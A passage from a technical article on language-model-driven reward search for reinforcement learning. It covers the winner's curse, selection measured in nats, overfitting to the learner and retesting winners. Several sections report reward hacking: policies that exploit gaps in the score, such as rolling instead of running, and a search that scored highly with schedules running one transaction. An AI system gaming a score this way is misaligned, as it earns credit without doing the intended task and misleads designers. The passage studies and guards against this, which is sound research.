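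Their measurements suggest that it can be optimistic to assume 80% of the winner's measured advantage is real. They picked winners among rewritten instructions using sets of 8 to 256 test questions, then checked the winners on questions not used in the selection. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage across nine combinations of models and tasks. They did not study reward code, but they note that the winner's curse should be worse when repeated runs of the same candidate give different results. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs.

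### When the error is permanent

The same calculation works for a different kind of error. Suppose training has no randomness, and F is the sum of the points a policy earns by doing what the designer wanted and the points it earns in ways the designer didn't want, such as rolling instead of running. If the unwanted points vary between candidates with standard deviation $s = 0.05$, independently of the wanted points, the algebra is unchanged. The best of 16 scores 0.75, of which 0.71 comes from wanted points and 0.04 from unwanted points.

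Retraining removes only the effect of luck. A winner that scored 0.75 through luck drops to 0.71 on average, but one that benefits from the gap scores 0.75 again.

With both kinds of error at 0.05 and $t$ still at 0.10, the best of 16 scores 0.77 in the search, 0.73 after retraining, and 0.69 by the designer's own standard. Overfitting to the learner would add another term, which would remain with new seeds and shrink only when the learning setup changes.

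In these examples, the winner's wanted quality still rises with more candidates, but that depends on extreme errors being about as rare as extreme quality. A loophole that few candidates find can break this pattern if it raises the score more than any real improvement does, because a candidate that exploits it will then win. If each candidate has a 1% chance of producing a policy that exploits such a loophole, the chance that at least one does is 15% among 16 candidates, 55% among 80 and 98% among 400.

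In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) observed this in a search over ordinary programs. They ran three evolutionary search methods 40 times each on several tasks. One task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly, but the scoring program did not check that a schedule contained all 100. Two of the 40 runs of a method called AdaEvolve found schedules that ran only one transaction. The expected score of one AdaEvolve run was 4,766, while the best of all 40 scored 21,277 with one of these schedules. A single run would probably not have exposed the flaw.

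### Measuring the pressure in nats

The size of the winner's curse depends on $t$ and $s$, which a designer may not know. Another measure of selection, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends only on $n$. It measures, in nats, how far the distribution of winning rewards has moved from the distribution of rewards that the language model writes.

Let $u$ be the fraction of all possible candidates that a given candidate beats on F. For a random candidate, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ falls below some value $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence from the uniform distribution is then

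$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.8 nats for the best of 16, 3.4 for the best of 80 and 5.0 for the best of 400. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that keeping the first sample that falls in a chosen set has a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of the set's probability. By this measure, 1.8 nats is as selective as picking at random from the top 16% of candidates, 3.4 nats from the top 3%, and 5.0 nats from the top 0.7%.

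The formula comes from research on selecting the outputs of language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier papers that used it, starting with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). That paper tested automatic measures of quality by using each one to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, then checking whether people agreed that the winners were better. As selection grew stronger, the results got worse much sooner with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, than with a model trained to predict human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" model so that they could track the true score while optimising an imperfect copy of it. They warn that optimising the copy too much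 can lower the true score.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$. If the outputs are flips of a fair coin and heads beats tails, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many flips there are. A language model will seldom write the same reward program twice, but ties in F limit the divergence in a similar way. If half of all candidates reach 100% success, the search can do no more than pick from that half, so the score's ceiling has the benefit of limiting the divergence to 0.69 nats here too.

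A count in nats doesn't measure harm, because the formula takes only the ranking from F. Counts also aren't comparable between different kinds of optimisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, policies trained with PPO had moved further in nats than best-of-$n$ selection at the same average reward, yet people judged the two about equally good. So it makes sense to compare two reward searches in nats, but not to compare the outer loop with the reinforcement learning inside it.

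### When candidates are revisions of a winner

All of these formulas assume independent candidates, but in a run of Eureka only the 16 in the first round are independent. The language model writes the other 64 by revising earlier winners. Revisions of the same parent resemble each other, so 64 of them offer fewer distinct chances than 64 fresh attempts. But because each round starts from an earlier winner, gains can also accumulate across rounds, which can't happen with 80 independent candidates. The 3.4 nats for a full run is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

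Five rounds of selection can accumulate the gap, while luck has to occur afresh in each round. Hu and Tang point out that the split between real gain and luck is the breeder's equation from genetics, by which offspring inherit only the heritable part of their parents' advantage. Revisions of a winner can inherit a tendency to produce rolling because it is in the reward code, but a lucky training seed isn't, so revisions of a lucky winner start from its true quality.

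Luck still matters in late rounds, when the candidates have become more alike. If the spread in true quality among revisions falls from 0.10 to 0.05 while training noise stays at 0.05, half of the winner's lead within a round is luck instead of a fifth. The problem is worse when most revisions are harmful. In an example from Hu and Tang, a change lowers true quality by one standard deviation of the noise. When it nevertheless appears to be an improvement, its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. In their experiments, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements.

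Eureka never measures its stored best reward again, so a reward that scored high by luck early on can block a better one later. Hu and Tang call this possibility lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, though they did not isolate it as the cause. In Eureka, lock-in affects only which reward the search returns, because each round revises the previous round's winner whether or not it beat the stored best. ERA-U keeps revising the stored best until a new candidate beats it, so lock-in could also affect what the language model writes next.

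The total effect can be large. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models revise their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates per round. When the loop scored candidates on the same 16 questions throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, they started a newer Qwen model with an instruction that was already good. With 16 questions, the loops' own scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the fresh questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

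Hu and Tang tried several rules that demanded stronger evidence before accepting a new winner, and none improved the final result over whole runs. One rule picked a winner on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It finished 1.6 points behind simply accepting the best candidate, a difference that could be chance. In their study, better measurement made the reported score more accurate, but applying stricter rules to the same measurements didn't produce better instructions. In a reward search, the closest equivalent to adding test questions is using more training seeds and evaluation episodes per candidate.

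### How to divide the candidates between rounds

A rising curve of the best score so far is weak evidence that revision works. Suppose a search has five rounds of eight candidates and feedback has no effect on the language model's output, so every candidate is a fresh attempt. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean after the first round, and the next four rounds add 0.34, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.09. The curve rises quickly and then flattens even without any benefit from revision.

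*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns of this kind in the methods it compares. It attributes them to the form of the rewards, most of which are weighted sums, so that later rounds mainly adjust the weights. That may well be right, but taking the maximum of more candidates would produce diminishing returns anyway. The comparison with CARD also points to diminishing returns, because CARD trains about a tenth as many policies as the other methods and does worse, but by less than the researchers expected.

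A fairer test holds the number of candidates fixed and changes how many are revisions. BIRD did this with Eureka on all ten of its Meta-World tasks. In one arrangement, the language model wrote 80 rewards in a single round with no feedback. In another, it revised a single reward through 80 rounds. Others used rounds of 2, 4, 8 or 16 rewards.

For the first 16 candidates, how they were divided into rounds made no clear difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), a single round of 16 did worst, and more rounds with fewer candidates in each did better. These are among the harder tasks, where a first attempt often fails and feedback can help correct it.

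With the full 80 candidates, most of that advantage disappeared. Five rounds of 16, Eureka's usual arrangement, scored 0.01 lower in task success than a single round of 80 (95% interval for the gap: 0.00 to 0.02). On the three hardest tasks the gap was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Ten rounds of eight also did about as well as the single round. Schedules that moved from large rounds to small ones, or the reverse, differed from both ten rounds of eight and the single round by no more than 0.02 on average.

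Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 beat one round of 32. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks were different and BIRD's newer language model, Claude Opus 5, may write better first attempts than GPT-4 did. Many of BIRD's Meta-World tasks were also close to their ceiling, which leaves little room for one arrangement to do better than another. And the sweep scored each run by the highest success rate at any checkpoint of any candidate, so luck affected the comparison.

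The selection pressure is easier to work out for the single round, because its 80 candidates are independent and the formulas apply directly. On these tasks, using a single round lowered the score little, if at all.

### Independent samples at equal cost

Research on evolutionary search over other kinds of programs has reached a similar conclusion by counting tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) instead of candidate programs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues examined the logs of 600 runs covering three methods and five tasks. Earlier studies had usually compared evolution with independent sampling by giving both the same number of candidates. But a prompt for revising a program contains the old program and part of the search's history, so a revision used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent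 attempt used 4,000 to 6,000. Equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

With GPT-5 mini and equal token budgets, evolution's best score was at most 5% above that of independent sampling on 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem of placing points in a triangle, where repeated small edits kept helping. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks, evolution led by 30% on average, so evolution's advantage depends on the model as well as the task.

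The researchers had to remove scoring exploits to make the comparison meaningful. Before they checked the programs, AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling on transaction scheduling by a factor of 5.06. Afterwards, the factor was 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates reached its score. Once an exploit wins, the revisions start from it and inherit the gap it uses.

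The argument about compute applies only partly to reward search. Every candidate reward needs a trained policy, and training takes the same compute whether the reward is a revision or a fresh attempt. Each of BIRD's searches on HumanoidBench took roughly 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a longer prompt makes little difference. A Meta-World search took about five hours on eight virtual processors, little enough that the language model's share of the compute could matter. Eureka's prompts also grow less than those in the token study, because Eureka keeps only the latest winner. The number of trained policies therefore remains a sensible unit for most reward searches, and the baseline to beat is independent sampling with the same number of policies.

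### Design choices that involve the score

BIRD tested thirty design choices, including several that change how F enters the search. It switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever that choice applied, with five seeds on each of nine tasks, and measured the effect on the benchmark score in units of the baseline's standard deviation. The choices that clearly helped were ranking by task success, summarising the feedback, showing the language model the last four turns of its history, and evaluating each policy at the checkpoint where it earned the most under its own candidate reward.

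Changing how the checkpoint is chosen is an especially useful way to limit selection on F. Crediting each reward with its highest F over training adds another maximum over noisy scores, whereas picking the checkpoint by the candidate's own reward keeps F's noise out of the choice. In BIRD's test, the version that picked checkpoints by the candidate's own reward clearly helped, and the version that used the highest F did not.

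Presenting the metric to the language model under a different name made no clear difference either. Someone might hide the name hoping to make it harder for the model to write rewards aimed at the metric. The test can't show whether this works, because it measured success by the benchmark score. If hiding the name made the policies exploit F less, their benchmark scores might fall, which would look like harm. The result on showing F to the model has the same problem. A proper test would need a measure, other than F, of what the designer wanted.

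Picking the best four of thirty design choices is also a selection. If none of the thirty had any effect, and a choice counted as helpful when its 95% interval lay above zero, an average of about 0.75 choices would pass by chance. Four is well above that, so at least some of the benefits are probably real. But the winner's curse applies here too, so the measured effects of those four are probably too large.

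### How far selection moves the reward code

BIRD's comparison with the reference reward, mentioned earlier, found that selection on F did not gradually make generated rewards more like an expert's on Meta-World. Its distance measure, EPIC, first removes the differences between two rewards that don't affect the best policy. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the rewards over a sample of situations and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Rewards that agree after this adjustment have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones have a distance of about 0.7.

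On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9, while random rewards were at 0.65. The generated rewards were therefore quite similar to the reference from the start. Between the first and last rounds, the distance rose significantly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell significantly in one. On four simple simulated bodies from Gym MuJoCo, the rewards from Eureka and RDA also moved slightly away from the reference, while CARD's moved closer. In both settings, distance from the reference barely predicted the benchmark score, although on individual tasks the correlation was as strong as 0.4 in one direction or the other.

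BIRD calculated these distances over situations that a competent policy encounters. Two rewards could agree in those situations and still score a humanoid hopping backwards differently, because a competent policy never does that. A small EPIC distance is therefore poor evidence that a reward has no loopholes.

Ma and colleagues made a rougher comparison in the original Eureka experiments. They calculated the correlation between Eureka's reward and the human-written one across all the situations a policy met during training, without EPIC's adjustments. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones and scored higher on F. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and a few rewards correlated negatively but did much better. These correlations look far weaker than BIRD's, but they come from different tasks. They also include differences that EPIC would have removed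 and data from early training, when the policy was still clumsy.

Ma and colleagues take the weak and negative correlations as signs that Eureka can discover new principles of reward design. They may be right, especially on hard tasks where the human reward was probably far from the best. But a reward that exploited a flaw in F would look the same on their plot, with a low correlation and a high score. Telling a discovery from an exploit requires examining what the policy does, or scoring it on something the search didn't select for.

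## Retraining the winning reward with new seeds and other learning algorithms

The check on a winning reward that takes the least compute is to train several new policies under it, with training seeds not used in the search, and average their scores. The search picked the reward partly because its one training run went well, so that run's score tends to be too high. The new runs were not selected for their scores, so their average estimates the reward's quality without this bias, known as the winner's curse. Five new runs add little compute to a search of 80 or 400 runs.

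The new runs use the same learning setup and the same F, so they can't show whether the reward is overfitted to that learner or whether F fails to measure what was intended.

### Six finalists on fresh seeds

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, ran two searches over rewards for agents in small grid worlds. Each reward was twelve numbers that set how much the agent gained from four kinds of event, such as picking up an object or opening a door. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts its proposals towards candidates that have scored well, and the other drew candidates at random. Neither search used a language model. Each search tried 120 candidates, training each with PPO on two tasks with three seeds per task. The score was the average success rate during training.

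Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each search with ten fresh seeds per task.

| Search | Candidate | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower in the retest, and the one with the highest search score was no longer the best of them. CMA-ES led random search by 0.10 before the retest and trailed it by 0.04 afterwards.

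The winner's curse predicts the fall, but it doesn't explain why the random-search finalists rose, since Metoyer had also picked them for their high scores. The rise could be chance, or the seeds in that search may have been harder. The scores were noisy. On one of the two tasks, each finalist succeeded under only two to five of the ten fresh seeds.

Metoyer kept the best retested reward from each search. This made the retest another round of selection, so the final comparison used 20 new seeds. Retesting also becomes selection when someone retests several finalists and keeps the best, or keeps retraining a disappointing winner until the average looks good. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them is safer.

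The winner still needs a retest even when every candidate used the same seeds. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but a search can still pick a candidate that happens to suit those seeds, much as Hu and Tang's loops picked instructions that suited their 16 questions. *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guide for users of the program-search system AlphaEvolve, recommends fixing the random seeds during the search and validating winners on held-out data afterwards.

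### How Ma and colleagues tested Eureka's winners

For the published comparison, Ma and colleagues trained five new PPO policies under each final reward. They measured F at ten checkpoints in each run, took the highest value, and averaged the five maxima. They did the same for the human-written rewards, L2R, and training directly on F. They reported that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

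The five new runs guard against the original training run having been lucky. But they use F, the metric the search maximised, and the same PPO implementation and settings as the search. The headline results therefore can't show whether Eureka's rewards overfit that learner or exploit flaws in F.

The 83% also seems to include ties. Ma and colleagues write in their results section that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

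The 52% is an average improvement on the normalised scale described earlier, where 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of the human reward, so it doesn't mean that the robots succeeded 52% more often. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which stops a few tasks from dominating the average. Without the limit, one reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. But the scale can still turn a modest difference into a large one. If training on F never succeeds and the human reward succeeds 10% of the time, a reward that succeeds 30% of the time already scores 3. Seven or eight tasks at the limit would be enough to produce an average improvement of 52%, even if the rewards for all the other tasks only matched the human ones.

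The results come from the best of five restarts per task, but Ma and colleagues don't specify which score they used to choose the best restart. If they chose the restart with the highest search score and only then trained the five new policies, the reported average isn't inflated by selecting lucky seeds. If they retrained the winners of all five restarts and reported the best average, this selection would inflate it somewhat. With a seed standard deviation of 0.10, the best of the five averages would be about 0.05 too high if all five rewards were equally good.

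Either way, the result describes the best of five searches, and someone who runs Eureka once should expect a worse result. The published confidence intervals don't cover variation between searches. For the two-handed tasks, they come from 100 training runs, five for each task's final reward, so they only show how the results might vary with new training seeds. The variation between searches may be large. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes automated reward design as a "high-variance problem" in which the average candidate fails and a designer needs several runs to find a good one.

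### Was the comparison with human rewards fair?

Ma and colleagues used the same number of checkpoints for each method. Taking the highest checkpoint raises every method's score, but it raises the score more when the learning curve fluctuates more. On the two-handed tasks, they found that Eureka's curves were on average less smooth than those of the human rewards. As an invented example, suppose both kinds of policy have stopped improving, and F fluctuates between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.05 under the human reward and 0.08 under Eureka's. If the fluctuations are independent, the best of ten checkpoints is about 0.08 too high for the human reward and 0.12 too high for Eureka's. Also reporting F at the last checkpoint would show whether the effect matters.

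It is hard to tell whether the PPO settings favoured the human rewards or Eureka's. The benchmark's developers had tuned the settings to make the human rewards work well, and Ma and colleagues suggest this is why Eureka's curves are less smooth. But Eureka also tried up to 400 rewards under the same settings and kept one that did well with them.

A more serious problem is that nobody had put the human rewards through a search of this size against F. Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that such a search would have improved those rewards a lot. When Eureka started from the human reward on several two-handed tasks, the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on all of them. On a task in which one hand pours from a kettle into a bucket held by the other, the human reward succeeded 11% of the time, while the best reward after one round of revision succeeded 91% of the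 time.

So part of Eureka's lead over the human rewards comes from having searched at all. Eureka's reward is still the better choice on F for someone who wants a working policy and has the compute for the search. But testing the claim that a language model designs better rewards than experts do would require giving the experts, or an automatic tuner working on their rewards, the same number of training runs.

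*Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares searches at equal budgets. It tests ARBO, in which a language model agent studies the whole search history before writing each batch of rewards, against five other automated methods. Across ten two-handed tasks, ARBO's mean success rate was 29.9% above the mean of the other five. This design avoids the budget problem, but the comparison doesn't include experts.

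### How many new runs are enough

Suppose a designer wants to know whether the winner really beats another reward, such as the runner-up or the reference reward. Each reward gets $n$ new training runs, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, $\delta$ has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

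$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The table shows the runs needed for each of the two rewards.

| True difference | $\sigma = 0.10$ | $\sigma = 0.20$ | $\sigma = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 63 | 142 |
| 0.05 | 63 | 252 | 566 |

With a seed standard deviation of 0.10, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 16 runs per reward. Those 32 runs use 40% as much compute as one Eureka search. With five runs per reward, as in the Eureka evaluation, each average has a standard error of about 0.045. A designer would then detect a true difference of 0.10 only about a third of the time, and could detect a difference 80% of the time only if it were about 0.18. The formula also slightly underestimates the runs needed when that number is small, because the designer has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few scores.

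Five runs are therefore enough to confirm that a reward with 80% success is better than one with 40%, but not to choose between two good candidates. Ma and colleagues could still reach a fairly reliable overall conclusion because they combined results from many tasks, but a conclusion about a single task is much less reliable.

Some tasks are even harder to measure because a policy either learns them or never does. Metoyer's CMA-ES winner solved one of its tasks under three of ten seeds, which is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. If each run scores 0 or 1 and succeeds 30% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.46, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 330 runs per reward. Hardly anyone can run a robot simulation that many times, so it is more honest to report that the retest can't separate the two rewards.

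An average success rate also hides differences between policies trained with the same reward. An average of 70% could mean that every policy succeeds on 70% of its attempts, or that seven policies in ten always succeed and three never learned. The second outcome would suit a user who needs only one good policy, but not someone who has to retrain every month. Mila's *RLiable*, a guide to reporting reinforcement learning results, recommends plotting how scores are distributed across runs. To estimate uncertainty, it recommends repeatedly resampling the runs within each task and recalculating the overall score.

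### When another learner ranks the rewards differently

More seeds make the average more precise, but only for the learner that the search used. The main evidence that this matters comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, in which Booth and colleagues (2023) give a formal definition of overfitting to the learner. A reward $R_1$ is overfit to a set of learning setups $D_1$ if some other reward $R_2$ does worse in $D_1$ but better across a wider range of setups $D$:

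$$\bar F(R_1, D_1) > \bar F(R_2, D_1) \quad \text{and} \quad \bar F(R_1, D) < \bar F(R_2, D)$$

Here $\bar F(R, D)$ is the average score of the policies that learners in $D$ produce when they train with the reward $R$. Whether a reward counts as overfit depends on $D$, so a designer should decide before testing which setups matter. For example, a reward that works only with PPO is fine for someone who will only use PPO.

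Booth and colleagues tested this in a modified version of Singh and colleagues' hunger-and-thirst grid. Episodes lasted 200 steps, and the score was again the number of steps without hunger. Each reward had four numbers, each chosen from nine values between −1 and 1. They excluded the rewards that obviously encouraged endless drinking, which left 5,196.

They trained ten agents under each reward using Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward each action is likely to bring in each state. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience changes the table, and the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99, 11% at 0.8, and 0.1% at 0.5.

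Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that train neural networks. DDQN is based on Q-learning but replaces the table with a network, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. Training each agent with these algorithms took 3 to 11 minutes, too long to test thousands of rewards, so they used 107 rewards that people had written in another part of the study. All 107 encoded the right task, at least in the easier layouts of the grid.

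For each pair of setups, they ranked the rewards by score and calculated Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of reward pairs ranked in the same order in both setups with the number ranked in opposite orders.

| Setups compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
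| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

These correlations are very low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means that two setups rank 56% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. PPO and A2C had the highest correlation, perhaps because they learn in similar ways. They were also the only two algorithms with the same best reward, which was the true score, giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

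Low correlations don't prove overfitting, since training noise also scrambles rankings. Booth and colleagues therefore retrained some of the most extreme cases. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 new runs at each setting, the 90% bounds on its average total were 86,653 to 101,922 with a discount factor of 0.8, but 4,965 to 20,234 with 0.99. This may be partly because a constant −1 adds up to about −100 in the long run at 0.99, but only −5 at 0.8. At 0.99, the value table would then take much longer to fill in, and the small advantage of a good state would be harder to detect.

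The largest gap between algorithms came from a reward that gives −0.1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.2 when it is only hungry, 0.5 when it is only thirsty and 1 when it is neither. Over ten runs, agents trained on this reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In the retest of 30 runs, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, estimated from the midpoints of the published bounds. The difference was still large and statistically significant, but it had shrunk by almost half, as the winner's curse would predict, because Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its extreme difference.

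The score in these experiments is the total over all of training, so it also measures how fast the agent learns. A reward that slowly produces an excellent policy would score badly here but might do well in Eureka, which uses the best checkpoint. Some of the disagreement between learners could therefore disappear with longer training.

The domain is also tiny, and nobody used a language model to search for these rewards. It's hard to say which way that biases the result. A four-number reward leaves little room for hints about how to do the task, so real reward code, with its distances, exponentials and penalties, can suit a particular learner in many more ways. But a language model tends to write conventional terms that people have used with many algorithms, whereas the 5,196 rewards include many combinations that no sensible designer would try.

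### Thirty experts at the same task

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, design rewards for this world. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. Each person tried 4.1 rewards on average. All but one added hints to the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

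Of the 22 experts who tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) overfitted. Booth and colleagues tested for this by training new agents on all of each expert's rewards, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the expert's own algorithm. They counted an expert as having overfitted if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. One expert rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

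This test is looser than the formal definition. It doesn't check that the submitted reward was better in the expert's own setup, and a discarded reward needs to win with only one of three algorithms. Each additional discarded reward was also another chance for one to win. So 68% probably overestimates overfitting in the strict sense, but it does show that people often discard rewards that would have worked much better with another learner.

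Separately, 53% of the 30 experts wrote rewards that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well as the best policy for the true score in all 12 layouts. Under one of the failed rewards, the best policy was to drink water forever. The share of rewards that passed was 83% with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% with them as far apart as possible.

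The usual cause was that experts rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being hungry and thirsty, so they gave it a positive reward, and the agent could keep collecting that reward by staying at the water. Generated code can contain the same mistake, as in the earlier example of the robot hands that held the scissors slightly open. A reward search has some protection that the experts lacked, because a policy that never eats gets a low F. But this protection works only if the search tests the layouts in which the reward fails.

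Retraining with another algorithm isn't the best way to find such mistakes, since a better learner may only find the endless drinking sooner. Knox and colleagues designed their sanity checks to apply to a reward whichever algorithm will optimise it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses the same hunger-and-thirst world to study another such check, a score for how well a reward's ranking of whole episodes matches an expert's preferences. None of these checks requires training, so they can't favour a particular learner, but they also can't predict whether a given learner will learn from the reward.

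### Generated rewards under a different learner

A search like Eureka fits rewards to its learner in two ways. It selects the reward that does best with one PPO configuration, and it gives the language model feedback on how well PPO optimised each component. The advice to rescale or drop a component that barely moves therefore applies to PPO with those settings, and another learner might have used that component well. Ma and colleagues did this deliberately, citing Booth and colleagues to argue that the language model needs detailed feedback on training because a reward's success depends on the algorithm. This feedback probably produces better policies, but it also makes overfitting to the learner more likely.

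Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024) report encouraging results from the most direct test of generated rewards with a changed learner, in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write a reward function together with extra features for the policy to observe, such as the distance to a target. They ran the search with the TD3 algorithm, then reused the reward and features with PPO and SAC, and performance still improved.

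However, the new learners received the extra features as well as the reward, so the features may account for some or all of the improvement. The generated reward was also added to the environment's own reward, so every learner still had a sound reward to learn from. In Eureka, the generated reward replaces the original completely. The test also shows that the winner was still useful with PPO and SAC, but not that it was still the best candidate.

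*LERO* (2025) reports more mixed results for teams of agents that learn together. In one task, a generated reward improved the algorithm MAPPO by 33.3%, while QMIX benefited more from generated observations. With a third algorithm, VDN, the reward may have conflicted with how it divides credit between agents. Similarly, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that different language models learn best from different reward models (the networks that score their outputs).

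None of these results shows how a whole set of generated candidates would rank under a second learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues measured for hand-written rewards. A designer can test this on a small scale by retraining the winner, a few other good candidates and the reference reward with another algorithm.

The reference reward also has to be retrained with the new algorithm, because a lower score for the winner might only mean that the algorithm is worse at the task. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), PPO needed many more steps than SAC or TD-MPC2 to reach strong performance on several simulated control tasks, and its final performance was similar on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose the winner scores 0.80 and the reference reward 0.60 in the original setup. If they score 0.55 and 0.35 with the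 new algorithm, the winner has kept its 0.20 lead. If they score 0.40 and 0.55, the winner was probably overfitted to the original algorithm.

Switching algorithms often changes several things at once. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which trains policies on progress measures written by a language model, uses a discount factor of 0.8 with PPO and 0.99 with SAC. Booth and colleagues found that this change in discount factor alone left the rankings nearly unrelated. It therefore makes sense to change only the discount factor or the learning rate first, which needs no new software, and to change the algorithm afterwards.

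The new learner's settings can also bias the comparison if someone has tuned them for the reference reward. A fair test gives each reward the same small tuning budget. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) shows that the best reward weights can depend on the learner's settings. In a simulated moon landing, the best weight for the distance term changed a lot with those settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed. Tuning rewards and settings together matched or beat tuning them separately, and the results varied less. But a reward tuned jointly with its settings depends on them even more, so anyone who reuses it should copy the settings too.

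Training length is also part of the learning setup. Wang and colleagues used shorter training runs in their search than in the final evaluation, which saves compute but favours rewards that work quickly. Longer training can also give a policy time to find a loophole. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies, with new seeds, on rewards that its method had repaired by adding a learned correction. These policies still performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as in the repair. If a designer plans to train for longer than the search did, the retest should include some runs of the planned length, with F measured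 at the end as well as at the best checkpoint.

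## Testing on environments and measures the search never saw

Retraining with new seeds or a new algorithm still tests a reward in the environment used to select it, with the same score F. A held-out test uses an environment, metric or judge that had no part in the search, and is run only after the search has finished. Designers can hold out four things.

| Held out | Example | What it can expose | What it misses |
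|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | New starting positions for a finished policy | A policy whose measured score was lucky | Anything the policy does in every episode, such as rolling instead of running |
| Environments | Retraining with the winning reward on another road | A reward that suits only the environment used in the search | A reward that suits only one learning algorithm, or a flaw in F that pays off on both roads |
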